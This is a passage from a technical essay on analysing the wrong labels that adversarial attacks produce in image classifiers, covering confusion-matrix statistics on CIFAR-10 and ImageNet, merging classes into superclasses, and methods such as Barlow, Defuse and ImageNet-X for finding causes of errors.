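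Larger alterations can also give images from many classes the same wrong label. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, applied 22 kinds of alteration to ImageNet photographs, imitating people who try to get banned pictures past a content filter. The alterations covered photographs with icons or text, twisted them, or pasted them into other scenes. They are plainly visible and do not use the model's gradient, so the altered images aren't adversarial inputs in the narrow sense. With some of the alterations, images from many classes are labelled "clock" or "elephant".

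The scoring rule may contribute to this. Stimberg and colleagues merged 207 ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses and scored each superclass by the average probability of its members. "Dog" has 109 members, "clock" has three and "elephant" has two. If a model gives the dog breeds a combined probability of 60% and the two elephant classes a combined 2%, the averages are 0.55% for "dog" and 1% for "elephant", so the label is "elephant". This should happen mainly on heavily altered images, where the model spreads its probability over many classes. A developer should therefore check how she computed the labels before treating a large column as a weakness of the model.

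For a large cell such as cat → dog, the natural response is to add training images that show the difference between the two classes, look for images with doubtful true labels, and run targeted attacks in both directions. For a large column, adding images of any single true class will probably help little, because the errors come from all of them. It makes more sense to examine the wrong label itself. For example, the training images for "cat" may be unusually varied, or the model may give that label to anything unclear. A targeted attack from every other class would show how easily images can be pushed to that label, and a second untargeted attack with a different loss would show whether the large column depends on the attack method. These suggestions are based on the pattern of errors in the tables, and the measurement studies did not test whether they reduce the errors.

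### How stable the groups are

A group is worth acting on only if it would still appear with a different attack or after another training run. The evidence for such persistence is strongest for the rows of the table, which show how fragile each true class is. Tian and colleagues tested four variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against five attacks, two of which did not use the attacked model's gradients. In all 20 combinations, automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least.

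The order of the other classes was less stable. In one of the four models, birds were the second most fragile class under standard PGD, with a robust accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 47.9% for deer. When the researchers rescaled the logits during the attack, robust accuracy fell to 33.3% for birds and 23.0% for deer, so the two changed places. Even if a class failed equally often under two attacks, its wrong labels could differ. For example, cats could be labeled as dogs under one attack and as frogs under the other.

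Changing the attack's loss changes the labels. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* introduces a loss called Jitter, which adds random noise to the model's outputs so that the attack explores more directions. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, Jitter produced a much wider range of label pairs than the loss used for the averaged tables. It also fooled the model on about 340 more of the 10,000 test images. However, the comparison counts a pair as present if it occurs even once, so a few images could account for much of the difference, and the main pairs may have stayed the same while rare ones appeared.

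The wrong labels also depend on how the size of a change is measured. Valentim and colleagues repeated their attacks with a limit of 0.5 on straight-line (L2) distance instead of the L∞ bound. The hand-designed network then misclassified vehicles as other vehicles more often, and the three related evolved networks misclassified fewer images as cats. DENSER's pattern of errors was much the same under both limits, although the L2 attack left it with an accuracy of about 22%.

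None of the CIFAR-10 or MNIST tables above belongs to a series that varies only ε. The closest evidence is from ImageNet, where *Almost for Free* (2026) reports that one network's five most common wrong labels at one attack strength did not overlap with its five most common at a higher strength. If something similar happens with ten classes, a table made at one ε would be a poor guide to errors at another.

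Models agree fairly well on which images are fragile. The 17 most robust models in the 19-model study all labelled 3,319 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack and all mislabelled 2,471, so they agreed on 58% of the images. The study does not report how often they also agreed on the wrong label. The contrast between DENSER and the other undefended models shows that agreement can be poor, but the cause is unclear because the networks also differed in how their developers prepared and varied the training images. Valentim and colleagues say that isolating the effect of architecture would require retraining all the networks under the same conditions.

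The effect of chance in training is also unknown. Runs of the same program differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the training images, and none of the five studies compares wrong-label tables from such runs. The developers of DENSER had published networks from five runs, but Valentim and colleagues attacked only the most accurate one. The tables are several years old. The 19-model study dates from 2021, and its best model labelled 63.3% of images correctly under the Jitter attack. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 described here cover particular attacks and do not tabulate the errors of newer robust models. For a current model, a developer would need to make their own table, preferably from at least two training runs and two attacks, and start with the groups that appear each time.

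## Measured wrong labels on ImageNet and the strain of a thousand classes

With ten classes, a developer can read the whole confusion matrix. ImageNet has 1,000, and its matrix has far more cells than its test set has images. The number of label pairs, K × (K − 1), grows roughly with the square of the number of classes:

| Collection | Classes | Label pairs | Test images | Average inputs per pair |
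|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90 | 10,000 | 111 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 999,000 | 50,000 | 0.05 |

The last column assumes one successful attack on every image. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has 50 images per class. Each row of the matrix has 999 cells off the diagonal, and 50 images can fill at most 50 of them, so at least 949 of them, about 95%, must be empty whatever the model's weaknesses are.

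### What an empty cell can prove

Suppose an attack makes the classifier label hens "ostrich" at some true rate r. The chance that none of 50 attacked hens receives that label is (1 − r)⁵⁰, which is still 5% at r = 5.8%. At the usual 95% confidence, a count of zero therefore rules out only rates above about 6%. If the errors fell evenly on all 999 wrong labels, each would receive about 0.1% of the hens, so a count of zero is compatible with a rate nearly 60 times the even share. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 hens.

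Cells with one or two images are hardly more informative. Even if every wrong label were random, about 1,200 cells would contain two or more images and about 20 would contain three or more, so a list of the fullest cells will have entries for any model. Checking a repair is also difficult. If a cell holds 5 of 50 hens before the repair and none after it, Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts, gives a probability of about 6% that chance alone would produce so large a change. That figure doesn't correct for the other cells the developer could have picked.

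More attacks help only if they use new images. Attacking the same 50 hen images from new starting points produces more adversarial inputs, but no new source images. Using all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would raise the average to only about 1.3 images per pair of true and wrong labels, and the model has already been fitted to those images.

Rows and columns contain more data than single cells. Each row, which is a true class, has 50 images, enough for a rough estimate of how fragile the class is. Tian and colleagues plotted 12 randomly chosen classes for an adversarially trained ImageNet model and found gaps in robust accuracy of up to 80 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 50 images each. A column, which is a wrong-label group, also has 50 inputs on average, but they could come from 50 different classes, in which case studying them together may reveal little.

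### Where transferred inputs land

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied wrong labels with seven networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two sizes of vision transformer. They used only the 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images that all seven labelled correctly. They altered these with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack and collected 289,244 inputs that transferred, meaning that an image altered against one network also got a wrong label from another. Of these, 173,549 came from PGD and 115,695 from Carlini–Wagner.

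In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the five classes that the receiving network had ranked highest for the unaltered image. The true class ranked first, so the wrong label in these cases was one of the next four. It was the second- or third-ranked class in 59.6% of all cases. A label chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes would be one of those four 0.4% of the time.

The paper's text gives the number of these inputs as 215,717, but that would be 74.6% of the total, not the reported 71.1%, which is about 205,700. The percentage is probably right and the count wrong, because the paper's separate figures for PGD (71.5%) and Carlini–Wagner (70.5%) combine to 71.1%.

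The result fits the formula for the gradient, which gives the most weight to classes that already have a high probability. Here the gradient came from a different network, so the networks must largely rank the same classes close to the true one. This pattern was weaker for the transformers. On images of living things, AlexNet's wrong label was among its top five predictions for the original image 87% of the time, compared with 56% for the smaller transformer.

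The experiment's design also favoured nearby labels. Ozbulak and colleagues stopped each attack once the image had become adversarial, so they often recorded a label just after the image crossed a boundary. A longer attack might have ended at a different label. However, their PGD bound was 38/255, nearly five times the usual bound for CIFAR-10, because they wanted many inputs to transfer. A bound that large leaves room to reach distant classes, yet most labels stayed close. It is also well above the level at which people start to notice the changes. The 289,244 inputs are not independent either, since each source image supplied about 15 of them.

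Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that many of these errors are plausible misclassifications and hardly count as adversarial successes. The attacks did cause them, since all seven networks had labelled the original images correctly. How much an error matters depends on how the classifier is used. Confusing two brown dog breeds is harmless in most products, but misreading a road sign, the example they use for comparison, can be fatal.

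### Correcting for the size of a group

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. Ozbulak and colleagues used this tree to sort the classes into about 60 groups, then counted how often the wrong label was in the same group as the true one. The two labels shared a group for 84.6% of the adversarial inputs made from images of canines and 44.3% of those made from images of hoofed mammals.

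But ImageNet has 130 canine classes and only 17 hoofed mammals. A wrong label drawn at random from the other 999 classes would stay among the canines 129 times in 999, or 12.9% of the time. For hoofed mammals the figure is 16 in 999, or 1.6%. Relative to a random guess, the order reverses:

| Group | Classes | Stayed in group | Random guess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 |
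| Device | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12.3 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 13.9 |
| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% | 27.7 |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 42.7 |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| Arachnid | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% | 65.3 |

The ratio overcorrects, however. Even if every attacked canine had received another canine label, the canine ratio could not exceed 7.7, while the ratio for hoofed mammals could reach 62. Comparing single classes inside and outside the group is fairer. For an attacked canine, each other canine class received on average 37 times as many labels as each class outside the group. For hoofed mammals the figure is 49. The order is still reversed, but the difference is much smaller than the ratios suggest.

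Groups of similar size can be compared directly. Canines and devices have almost the same number of classes, but wrong labels stayed within the group two and a half times as often for canines as for devices. The device group covers things that share a purpose but don't look alike. For mechanisms, wrong labels stayed within the group barely more often than they would by chance, so the category is hardly a group for these networks.

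A random guess is still a crude baseline because it assumes that all wrong labels are equally common. If attacks gave every image a dog label, dog images would get other dog labels for that reason alone. Separating this effect from a tendency to stay within the group would require the share of other images that received a dog label, but the published tables cover only the labels given to images that started in a group.

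The rates barely changed with the attack. Canines stayed in their group 85.7% of the time under PGD and 83.2% under Carlini–Wagner. The rates varied more between networks. Birds stayed in their group 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 60% for the smaller transformer, and the rate for musical instruments ranged from 26% to 55%. A developer can probably apply a broad pattern such as "dogs become other dogs" to another model, but not the specific rates.

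### Distance in meaning and distance in appearance

Group membership is all or nothing, so "tabby cat" and "teapot" count as equally wrong labels for a wolf because both are outside the canines. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, proposed two graded measures. They measured closeness in meaning by Wu–Palmer similarity, which is twice the depth of the closest shared ancestor in WordNet divided by the sum of the two words' depths. It equals 1 for identical classes, and they counted a wrong label as semantically distant if the similarity was below 0.7. They measured closeness in appearance by the cosine of the angle between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer, and counted a label as visually distant if the cosine was below 0.1. About 95% of class pairs fall below each threshold, so a random wrong label would count as distant about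 95% of the time.

The experiments attacked 10,000 correctly labelled validation images on each of four networks. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for small changes, produced the wrong labels closest in meaning to the true ones. After DeepFool, the true class never fell below third place in the ranking, and in almost every case the top two classes had swapped places. PGD pushed the true class much further down and produced more distant labels. Among the attacks that compute a separate change for each image, the one aimed at the least likely class produced the most distant labels.

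The most distant labels came from universal perturbations, where the attacker computes a single change and adds it to every image. With one such change, GoogLeNet gave all 50,000 validation images labels from only 17% of the classes. Mopuri and colleagues call the favoured classes "sinks". They appear as large columns in the confusion matrix, like those in some of the CIFAR-10 tables, and the group for one sink can contain images of hundreds of classes.

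Their scores average over all images and count an unsuccessful attack as zero, so a low score can mean that the wrong labels were close to the correct ones or that few attacks succeeded. DeepFool's low score reflects close labels, because the attack often fooled the networks.

The two measures can also disagree. Under DeepFool, GoogLeNet confused brain coral with jackfruit. Their Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.46 is unremarkable, since half of all class pairs score above 0.4, but their visual similarity of 0.23 is more than twice the 95th percentile. Backgrounds and containers can also make classes look alike to the network. Eggnog usually appears in a bowl, and the network's vectors for "eggnog" and "mixing bowl" have a similarity of 0.25. These errors look severe when judged by meaning, but visual similarity makes them easy to understand and is more useful for choosing training images.

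The visual measure comes from the model itself, so it measures similarity within the model, which may differ from similarity as people judge it. It may also predict attacks less well in networks with more dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment that squeezed the last representation of vision transformers to a few dimensions. With two dimensions, the geometry of the class vectors strongly predicted the structure of an attack on the pixels, but with ten the correlation was weaker. Ordinary ImageNet networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions in their last representation. The experiment did not test networks of that kind, but if the trend continues, the angle between two classes would be only a rough guide to which wrong label an attack produces.

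### When more than one label is right

Sorting by wrong label assumes that the label is wrong, which is often doubtful on ImageNet. Each photograph has one official label, but about a fifth show things from several classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ox in front of a barn and a fence, all three of which are ImageNet classes. The official label is "ox", so the answer "barn" counts as a mistake. Other classes overlap by definition. A "tusker" is any animal with tusks, including African elephants, which also have their own class.

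In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a transformer with three billion weights made on about 20,000 validation images. An earlier panel had already recorded which labels it accepted for each image. A panel of five examined the mistakes, and in one case identified a yellow car as a taxi by recognising a bridge in the background and then searching for pictures of that city's taxis. They concluded that 298 of the 676, or 44%, were correct or unclear, or had a faulty official label. They judged about 40% of the remaining 378 to be major mistakes that most people would not make.

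These were ordinary mistakes on unaltered images. An attack may easily produce labels that count as wrong but correctly describe something in the image. If a picture labeled "ox" also shows a barn, the classifier already gives "barn" some probability, so an attack may well produce that label. If the developer then adds the attacked image to the training set with the single label "ox", she trains the model to ignore the barn. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images to which all seven networks gave the official label. This probably removed the worst cases, but many images with a second valid label must remain. Some of the labels in their 71% are therefore correct descriptions, and nobody has measured how many.

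Vasudevan and colleagues also looked for patterns among the 378 real mistakes. They counted 481 confusions between classes, since an image can have several correct labels. Most pairs of classes occurred only once or twice, even with both directions counted together. The two most frequent pairs, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, occurred five times each. That is far more than chance would give, but the two pairs together make up only 2% of the confusions. The researchers concluded that cleaning or adding data for a small number of classes would not fix a large fraction of the mistakes.

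That is a serious problem for choosing training images by label pair. It may be less severe under attack, because a weaker model makes thousands of errors under a strong attack, and some pairs could contain many of them. But the number of pairs is the same, and so are the 50 images per class.

The review also covers a second model, which combined the weights of several networks. Both this model and the first misclassified about 170 of the same images, and they gave the same wrong label in all but 28 cases. Two strong models can therefore agree on the wrong label as well as on which images they get wrong, at least for ordinary mistakes.

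### Merging classes, and what each merger hides

Merging related classes into superclasses would reduce the number of cells and help keep very similar labels from splitting one weakness between several groups. The CLIP-based attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* made the chosen target the top label for 67% of ImageNet images on average, and put it among the top five for 95%. For the 28% that make up the difference, the target was in the top five but another label came first. The paper attributes this to the many near-synonyms among the 1,000 classes. Sorting by exact label would scatter these inputs across groups, although the attack pushed them all towards the same class.

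A modest merger of classes still leaves too few images per pair, however. Peychev and colleagues went through all 1,000 classes by hand and formed 161 superclasses, grouping those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse and leaving 74 classes on their own. The resulting 235 units form about 55,000 pairs, so there is still less than one validation image per pair. To average 50 inputs per pair, a developer would have to merge the classes into about 32 superclasses.

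**Merging by WordNet** is the easiest option because the tree already exists and does not depend on the model. But the tree groups classes by meaning, and some of its branches don't match how a network groups images, as the figures for "mechanism" show. Vasudevan and colleagues counted confusing "goblet" with "vase" as a fine-grained error, although the two are four steps apart in the tree. Fine-grained errors made up 81% of the errors closest in the tree, and still 54% of those at a distance of three steps.

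Merging classes also hides the most wrong labels where the dataset divides its classes most finely. In the data of Ozbulak and colleagues, canines make up 13% of the source images but account for 18% of the adversarial inputs, or about 21 per image, compared with about 12 for birds and 15 for hoofed mammals. Merging each group and counting only the labels outside it lowers these figures to 3.3 for both canines and birds and 8.2 for hoofed mammals. Canines go from the most fragile of the three groups to one of the two least fragile, without any change to the model. This way of counting is certainly wrong for an app that identifies breeds, though it may be right for a car.

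**Merging by measured confusion** joins the classes that the model mixes up. It could join brain coral with jackfruit, which merging by WordNet would not do. The rough symmetry that Tian and colleagues saw in their colour-coded grids extended to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the confusions have some structure that merging could use. But with 50 images per class, such a grid can only reveal blocks of related classes, not establish that any particular pair is symmetric.

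If a developer forms superclasses from the largest cells and then reports, on the same images, that most errors stay within a superclass, her reasoning is circular. She needs one set of images to form the groups and another to test them. A sink would also group unrelated classes together, because many of them are confused with it. The groups would be specific to one model and one attack, and might not suit even the same attack at another strength. The most serious problem is that this method merges the classes the model separates worst, so the table no longer shows the model's largest weaknesses.

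**Merging by harm** joins classes whose confusion does little harm. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) gives the example of video surveillance, where mistaking "playing" for "running" matters little, but mistaking "robbing" for "running" may matter a great deal. The paper's experiments, however, use a biological tree as a substitute for harm. The dataset, iNaturalist-H, contains photographs of 1,010 kinds of living things arranged in eight levels, and the severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest branch that contains both labels.

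Shared descent is a poor measure of how harmful a mistake is. The death cap and Caesar's mushroom belong to the same genus, so a tree of this kind would call their confusion minor, even though the death cap is deadly and Caesar's mushroom is edible. Calling the deadly one edible is also far worse than the reverse, but merging the two classes treats both mistakes alike. A developer who can estimate the harm of each mistake does better to keep the cells separate, multiply each count by its harm and add up the results. The total is much less noisy than any single cell, provided that a few very harmful and very rare mistakes do not dominate it.

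Jeanneret and colleagues also recorded the average severity of mistakes before and after an attack. Fifty rounds of PGD cut one adversarially trained model's accuracy from 31% to 12%, but the average severity barely changed, from 3.21 to 3.20. Most of the mistakes after the attack were already there before it, which could hide a difference in the new ones. But if the old mistakes did not change, the new ones must also average about 3.2. The mixture of wrong labels for CIFAR-10 cats was similarly stable.

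Merging labels after the attack has a flaw however the groups are formed. An ordinary untargeted attack succeeds when it turns one terrier into another, so it does not need to find a label outside the dogs. After merging, the image counts as robust, although nobody has tested whether a change within the bound could make the model label it a truck. Jeanneret and colleagues built attacks that do test this. One leaves the true class's near relatives out of the loss, so only distant classes count. Another adds up the probabilities of all the classes on a branch and attacks the choice between branches (in practice it uses the largest logit on each branch, which is faster and gives nearly the same result). Of their three kinds of attack, the branch attack produced the most severe mistakes but fooled the model least often. An attack restricted to fairly close relatives could reduce accuracy even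 more than ordinary PGD. Distant labels are therefore harder to reach, but an empty block in a merged table does not show that an attack cannot produce them.

Peychev and colleagues used their superclasses to sort the ordinary mistakes of 962 models automatically. Confusion within a superclass explained up to 88% of the mistakes on living things, but only up to 50% of those on man-made objects. Mistakes on objects more often had other causes, such as an item in the picture that has no ImageNet class, or surroundings that suggested the wrong label. For example, one model labelled a picture of a ski mask in the Alps as "ski", though it shows no skis. A developer looking for mistakes with unusual causes could therefore merge the classes that look alike, which would remove most of the mistakes on living things and leave the more varied mistakes on objects.

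The sorting depends on judgement, as Peychev and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 378 mistakes that the human panel reviewed, their program left 62 unexplained and matched the panel's verdict on 73% of the rest. It also assigns the mildest explanation whenever several fit, so a dog that the model recognised only from the lawn around it would count as a harmless mix-up if the wrong label was another breed. The superclasses also overlap. The 161 groups average 6.7 members, which would require about 1,080 classes if none were shared, but only 926 were available. Someone would have to assign each shared class to a single group before the groups could serve as the rows and columns of a merged table.

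### Models that accept any text as a label

In newer systems such as CLIP, the number of classes isn't fixed. These models turn an image and a piece of text into two vectors and measure the angle between them. To classify a photograph, the user types in a list of labels, and the model picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. A list of 50 labels has 2,450 ordered pairs of right and wrong labels, and a list of 5,000 has almost 25 million. The same altered image can move from one wrong-label group to another when the user adds a label to the list, even though the model hasn't changed. If the list contains both "dog" and "terrier", many pictures will have two right answers.

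Such models can be tested at any level of detail by typing in broader words. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, did this with three versions of CLIP that earlier researchers had trained on adversarial inputs for ImageNet's ordinary classes. They attacked the three versions at the level of superclasses, with labels such as "equine" in place of "horse" and "zebra". All three performed poorly, even with fewer and broader labels, because the training had protected the boundaries between the fine classes and the attack targeted different boundaries.

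Inputs made against the superclasses also fooled the models on the ordinary classes, more often as the bound increased. This is partly expected, since an image that the model no longer recognises as any kind of equine is unlikely to be classified as a horse. It still means that a developer can attack the superclasses, where there are far fewer pairs to count, and find failures on the ordinary classes that a test at only one level could miss.

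The choice of words then matters as much as the choice of groups. For collections without a ready-made tree, Dong and colleagues asked ChatGPT to propose superclasses and checked the answers by hand. Their examples for ImageNet include the parent "car" with the children "taxi" and "freight car". A freight car is a railway wagon and has little in common with a taxi beyond the word "car", so the merged group would combine two vehicles that a model may confuse with entirely different things.

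## Different causes behind the same wrong label

A table of labels can show that a classifier mistook 40 photographs for trucks, but not why. To find out, a developer can look for visible differences between those photographs and correctly labelled photographs of trucks. Several research groups have automated this comparison. Most studied mistakes on unaltered images, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to adversarial images.

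### A decision tree for errors

Barlow is a method that describes, in a few simple rules, which images a classifier tends to get wrong. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, tested it on ImageNet classifiers. It goes as follows:

1. Run every image through a second network that has had adversarial training. The numbers in its last internal representation are the image's features.
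2. Choose a group of images, such as all those that the classifier under study labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback" (a dog breed), and mark each label as right or wrong.
3. For each feature, compute the mutual information with these marks, which is how much the feature's value reduces the uncertainty about whether the label is wrong. Keep the 20 features with the highest values.
4. Fit a decision tree to these features, at most three levels deep. Each level splits the images by whether one feature is above or below a threshold.
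5. Report the end branches, or leaves, where errors concentrate. In the main evaluation, a leaf had to have an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the group's average and contain at least 20% of the group's errors.

The features come from an adversarially trained network because such features are easier for people to interpret. For each feature, Barlow shows the images where its value is highest, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the feature. In one example, the heatmaps covered a monkey's body, tail and face in different pictures, and the exaggerated versions narrowed the feature to the limbs and tail. The classifier under study can be a different network, in which case the features describe the images but may play no part in the classifier's decisions.

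Singla and colleagues used ImageNet's training photographs, about 1,300 per class, because 50 test images per class were too few. None of the photographs was an adversarial input, so the trees explain ordinary errors, even for the adversarially trained classifier that the researchers also examined. A developer could count an image as an error if an attack on it succeeded, but should take the features from the original image, because the attack may change the features as well as the label.

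### Predicted class or true class

Grouping by predicted class is the version that matches wrong-label groups. All the images labelled "forklift" are either real forklifts or members of the wrong-label group "forklift", and the tree looks for what separates the two. Grouping by true class instead compares the forklifts that the classifier recognised with those it missed. These are some of the leaves from one-level trees for an ordinary ResNet-50:

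| Group | What images in the leaf lack | Error rate in the group | Error rate in the leaf | Share of the group's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback" | Dog collar | 20.9% | 31.8% | 45.6% |
| Labelled "syringe" | Measurement marks | 20.2% | 35.2% | 48.9% |
| Labelled "forklift" | Orange vehicle | 10.5% | 23.8% | 88.9% |
| Real purses | Buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Real tiger cats | Close-up face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
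| Real hogs | Pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% |

A missing collar is a weak explanation for the "ridgeback" errors. From the figures in the table, about 16% of the images given that label that do have a collar are also mislabelled, and they make up more than half of the group's errors. A missing orange vehicle is a stronger explanation for the "forklift" errors, since only about 2% of the labels are wrong when the vehicle is present. But even this leaf shows only what the mislabelled images lack, and they may come from many classes and have little else in common.

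Singla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cause. A spurious correlation is a feature that often appears with a class but is unrelated to it, such as greenery around monasteries. An overemphasised feature belongs to the class, but the classifier relies on it too much, such as the buckle on a purse. Singla and colleagues suggest adding more varied photographs to correct spurious correlations and masking the feature in some training images to correct overemphasis.

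One of their suggestions is to add photographs of ridgebacks without collars. That may help the classifier recognise ridgebacks, but the errors in the "ridgeback" leaf are images of other classes. The extra photographs could even make it mislabel more collarless dogs of other breeds as ridgebacks. Adding collarless images of the classes it mistakes for ridgebacks would address these errors more directly.

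Trees for true classes worked better than trees for predicted classes. With one level, 60% of the 1,000 true classes had a leaf that met both thresholds, compared with 21% of the predicted classes. With three levels, the shares were 90% and 65%. True classes also did better for the adversarially trained classifier, and when Singla and colleagues compared groups with similar error rates. A likely reason is that images with the same true label resemble one another, while images given the same wrong label can come from any other class.

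Singla and colleagues also tested whether people could understand the features. In a study with 312 online workers, the average worker found more than 800 of 1,200 visualisations fairly easy to describe. But workers sometimes disagreed about what they saw. Their descriptions of one supposedly easy feature, found in images of scuba divers, included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like".

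Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft then each examined two groups of errors. All could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could do so for both. The others had trouble partly because some features combined several things, such as sky and wires. The practitioners most often proposed collecting more data. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that the study did not check whether the practitioners' explanations were correct.

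### Regions of similar failures

Defuse, introduced by Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, does work with inputs made to fool a classifier, but no small bound ε limits how far they differ from the originals. They come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and rebuilds an image from it. A small change to the code gives a slightly different image, such as a digit with thinner strokes. The method has four steps:

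1. Make small random changes to the latent codes of the training images, rebuild the images, and keep those that the classifier mislabels.
2. Sort the codes of these images into clusters, with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters, and discard the smallest.
3. Show people ten images from each cluster. If more than half of their labels disagree with the classifier's, keep the cluster as a misclassification region and give all its images the majority label.
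4. Generate 256 images from each region and fine-tune the classifier on them together with its original training data.

Slack and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs. They hired workers to label the digits but labelled the signs themselves, because the 43 types require some specialist knowledge.

| Data set | Candidate clusters | Regions kept | Test accuracy, before and after | Accuracy in the regions, before and after |
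|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44 | 19 | 98.3%, 99.1% | 29.1%, 96.4% |
| SVHN | 32 | 6 | 93.2%, 92.8% | 31.2%, 99.9% |
| German traffic signs | 38 | 8 | 98.7%, 97.7% | 27.8%, 85.6% |

The gains in the regions are large, but the test there was easy because the images for fine-tuning and testing came from the same small regions. For house numbers and signs, the researchers narrowed the regions further so that every image would show the same class. Many test images must have been close to copies of training images. The researchers also did not search again for failures in the repaired classifiers. On traffic signs, fine-tuning raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 1.3% to 2.3%.

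For comparison, Slack and colleagues fine-tuned on individually labelled images without using the regions. This raised accuracy in the regions to 58.3% for MNIST and 65.4% for SVHN. They call the improvement marginal, although accuracy doubled on both, and credit the clustering for the difference. But the amount of data probably differed too. Ten labelled images from each of 44 clusters give 440 digits, while 256 images from each of 19 regions give 4,864. Clustering still has a practical advantage, since one label can cover hundreds of generated images.

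Several regions can contain inputs of the same class. Of ten MNIST regions picked at random, five contained sixes and two contained fours. Several traffic-sign regions contained 50 km/h signs. The classifier labeled one style of thin 6 as a 1, and some 50 km/h signs as 80 km/h signs. The paper does not list the wrong label for every region, so it is unclear how many regions share the same true and wrong labels.

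### One wrong label, two remedies

A single label pair can combine errors with different causes. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, found that BLIP, a model that matches images with text, tends to label black bears as sloth bears when a man-made object such as a zoo's iron fence is in the picture. A black bear with an unusually shaggy coat might get the same wrong label for a different reason, since sloth bears are shaggy. Suppose an attack on 400 photographs of black bears gives these (invented) results:

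| Photographs | Number | Labelled "sloth bear" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, ordinary coat | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| No fence, shaggy coat | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| No fence, ordinary coat | 240 | 12 | 5% |
| All | 400 | 84 | 21% |

Adding photographs of black bears behind fences and of sloth bears in the wild should reduce the fence errors, because a fence would no longer be evidence for either species. Adding photographs of shaggy black bears without fences would do little to reduce those errors but could help with the other 32. Extra photographs of ordinary black bears in the forest would probably not help with either group.

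If the fence photographs worked perfectly and brought the first rate down to 5%, the group would shrink from 84 images to 48. The repair would have removed one cause and left the other untouched, but the total alone would make it look like a partial success. A developer therefore needs to measure each subgroup's rate again after the repair.

A developer can also check an explanation by making new pictures that fit it. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) uses an image generator to search for descriptions whose pictures cause many more errors than generic pictures of the same class. A developer can limit the search to one wrong label. If the classifier often labelled generated black bears "sloth bear" when they were behind fences, but not when the same bears were shown without fences, the evidence that the fence causes the error would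 be much stronger.

### Causes that cross labels

Some causes affect images in many classes, and sorting by wrong label scatters their effects. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had people describe all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An annotator compared each image with three typical ones from its class and marked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, background, texture or an object in the way. The researchers then compared the errors of 2,200 models using this ratio:

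error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

It also equals the factor's share of the errors divided by its share of all images. In the bear example, the ratio for fences is 50% / 21%, or about 2.4.

Annotators marked pose and background as different in about 80% of the images, so most images had an unusual pose or background whether or not they were misclassified. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only the most important factor for each image. Models did comparatively well on images whose main difference was pose, and background raised the error rate only slightly.

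Texture, blocked objects and unusual subtypes of a class, such as a different breed, were much more over-represented among the errors. A vision transformer that labelled 84% of all images correctly mislabelled about a third of the images with each of these factors, or 2.0 to 2.1 times its overall error rate. Models with different designs and training methods had similar weaknesses.

A wrong-label group can be too small to reveal a cause. In at most about 1% of the images, the chief difference was that another object blocked the main one. If such images are twice as common among the errors, a wrong-label group of 50 would contain about one. A developer would probably miss the problem in that group but could find it by pooling errors from every label.

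The pattern differs by type of object, however. The transformer had trouble with blocked objects in pictures of boats and snakes, while its mistakes on dogs were more often associated with pictures containing several objects or with differences between breeds.

Correcting a shared cause of errors can increase errors from other causes. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues randomly varied the colours of training images, the models handled changes in colour and brightness better but changes in pose worse. Some of the models' apparent weaknesses may be due to mistakes in the official labels, which earlier reviewers had found less accurate for the same factors associated with model errors. Only one person annotated each image. All the images were unaltered, so the ratios could be different under attack.

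### The cost and reliability of subgroups

Finding subgroups takes a lot of human work. If five workers label ten images from each of Defuse's 44 candidate clusters for MNIST, they make 2,200 judgements to confirm 19 regions. For SVHN, they make 1,600 judgements to confirm six. Some images were also ambiguous, and in the SVHN regions only two thirds of the votes on average went to the majority label.

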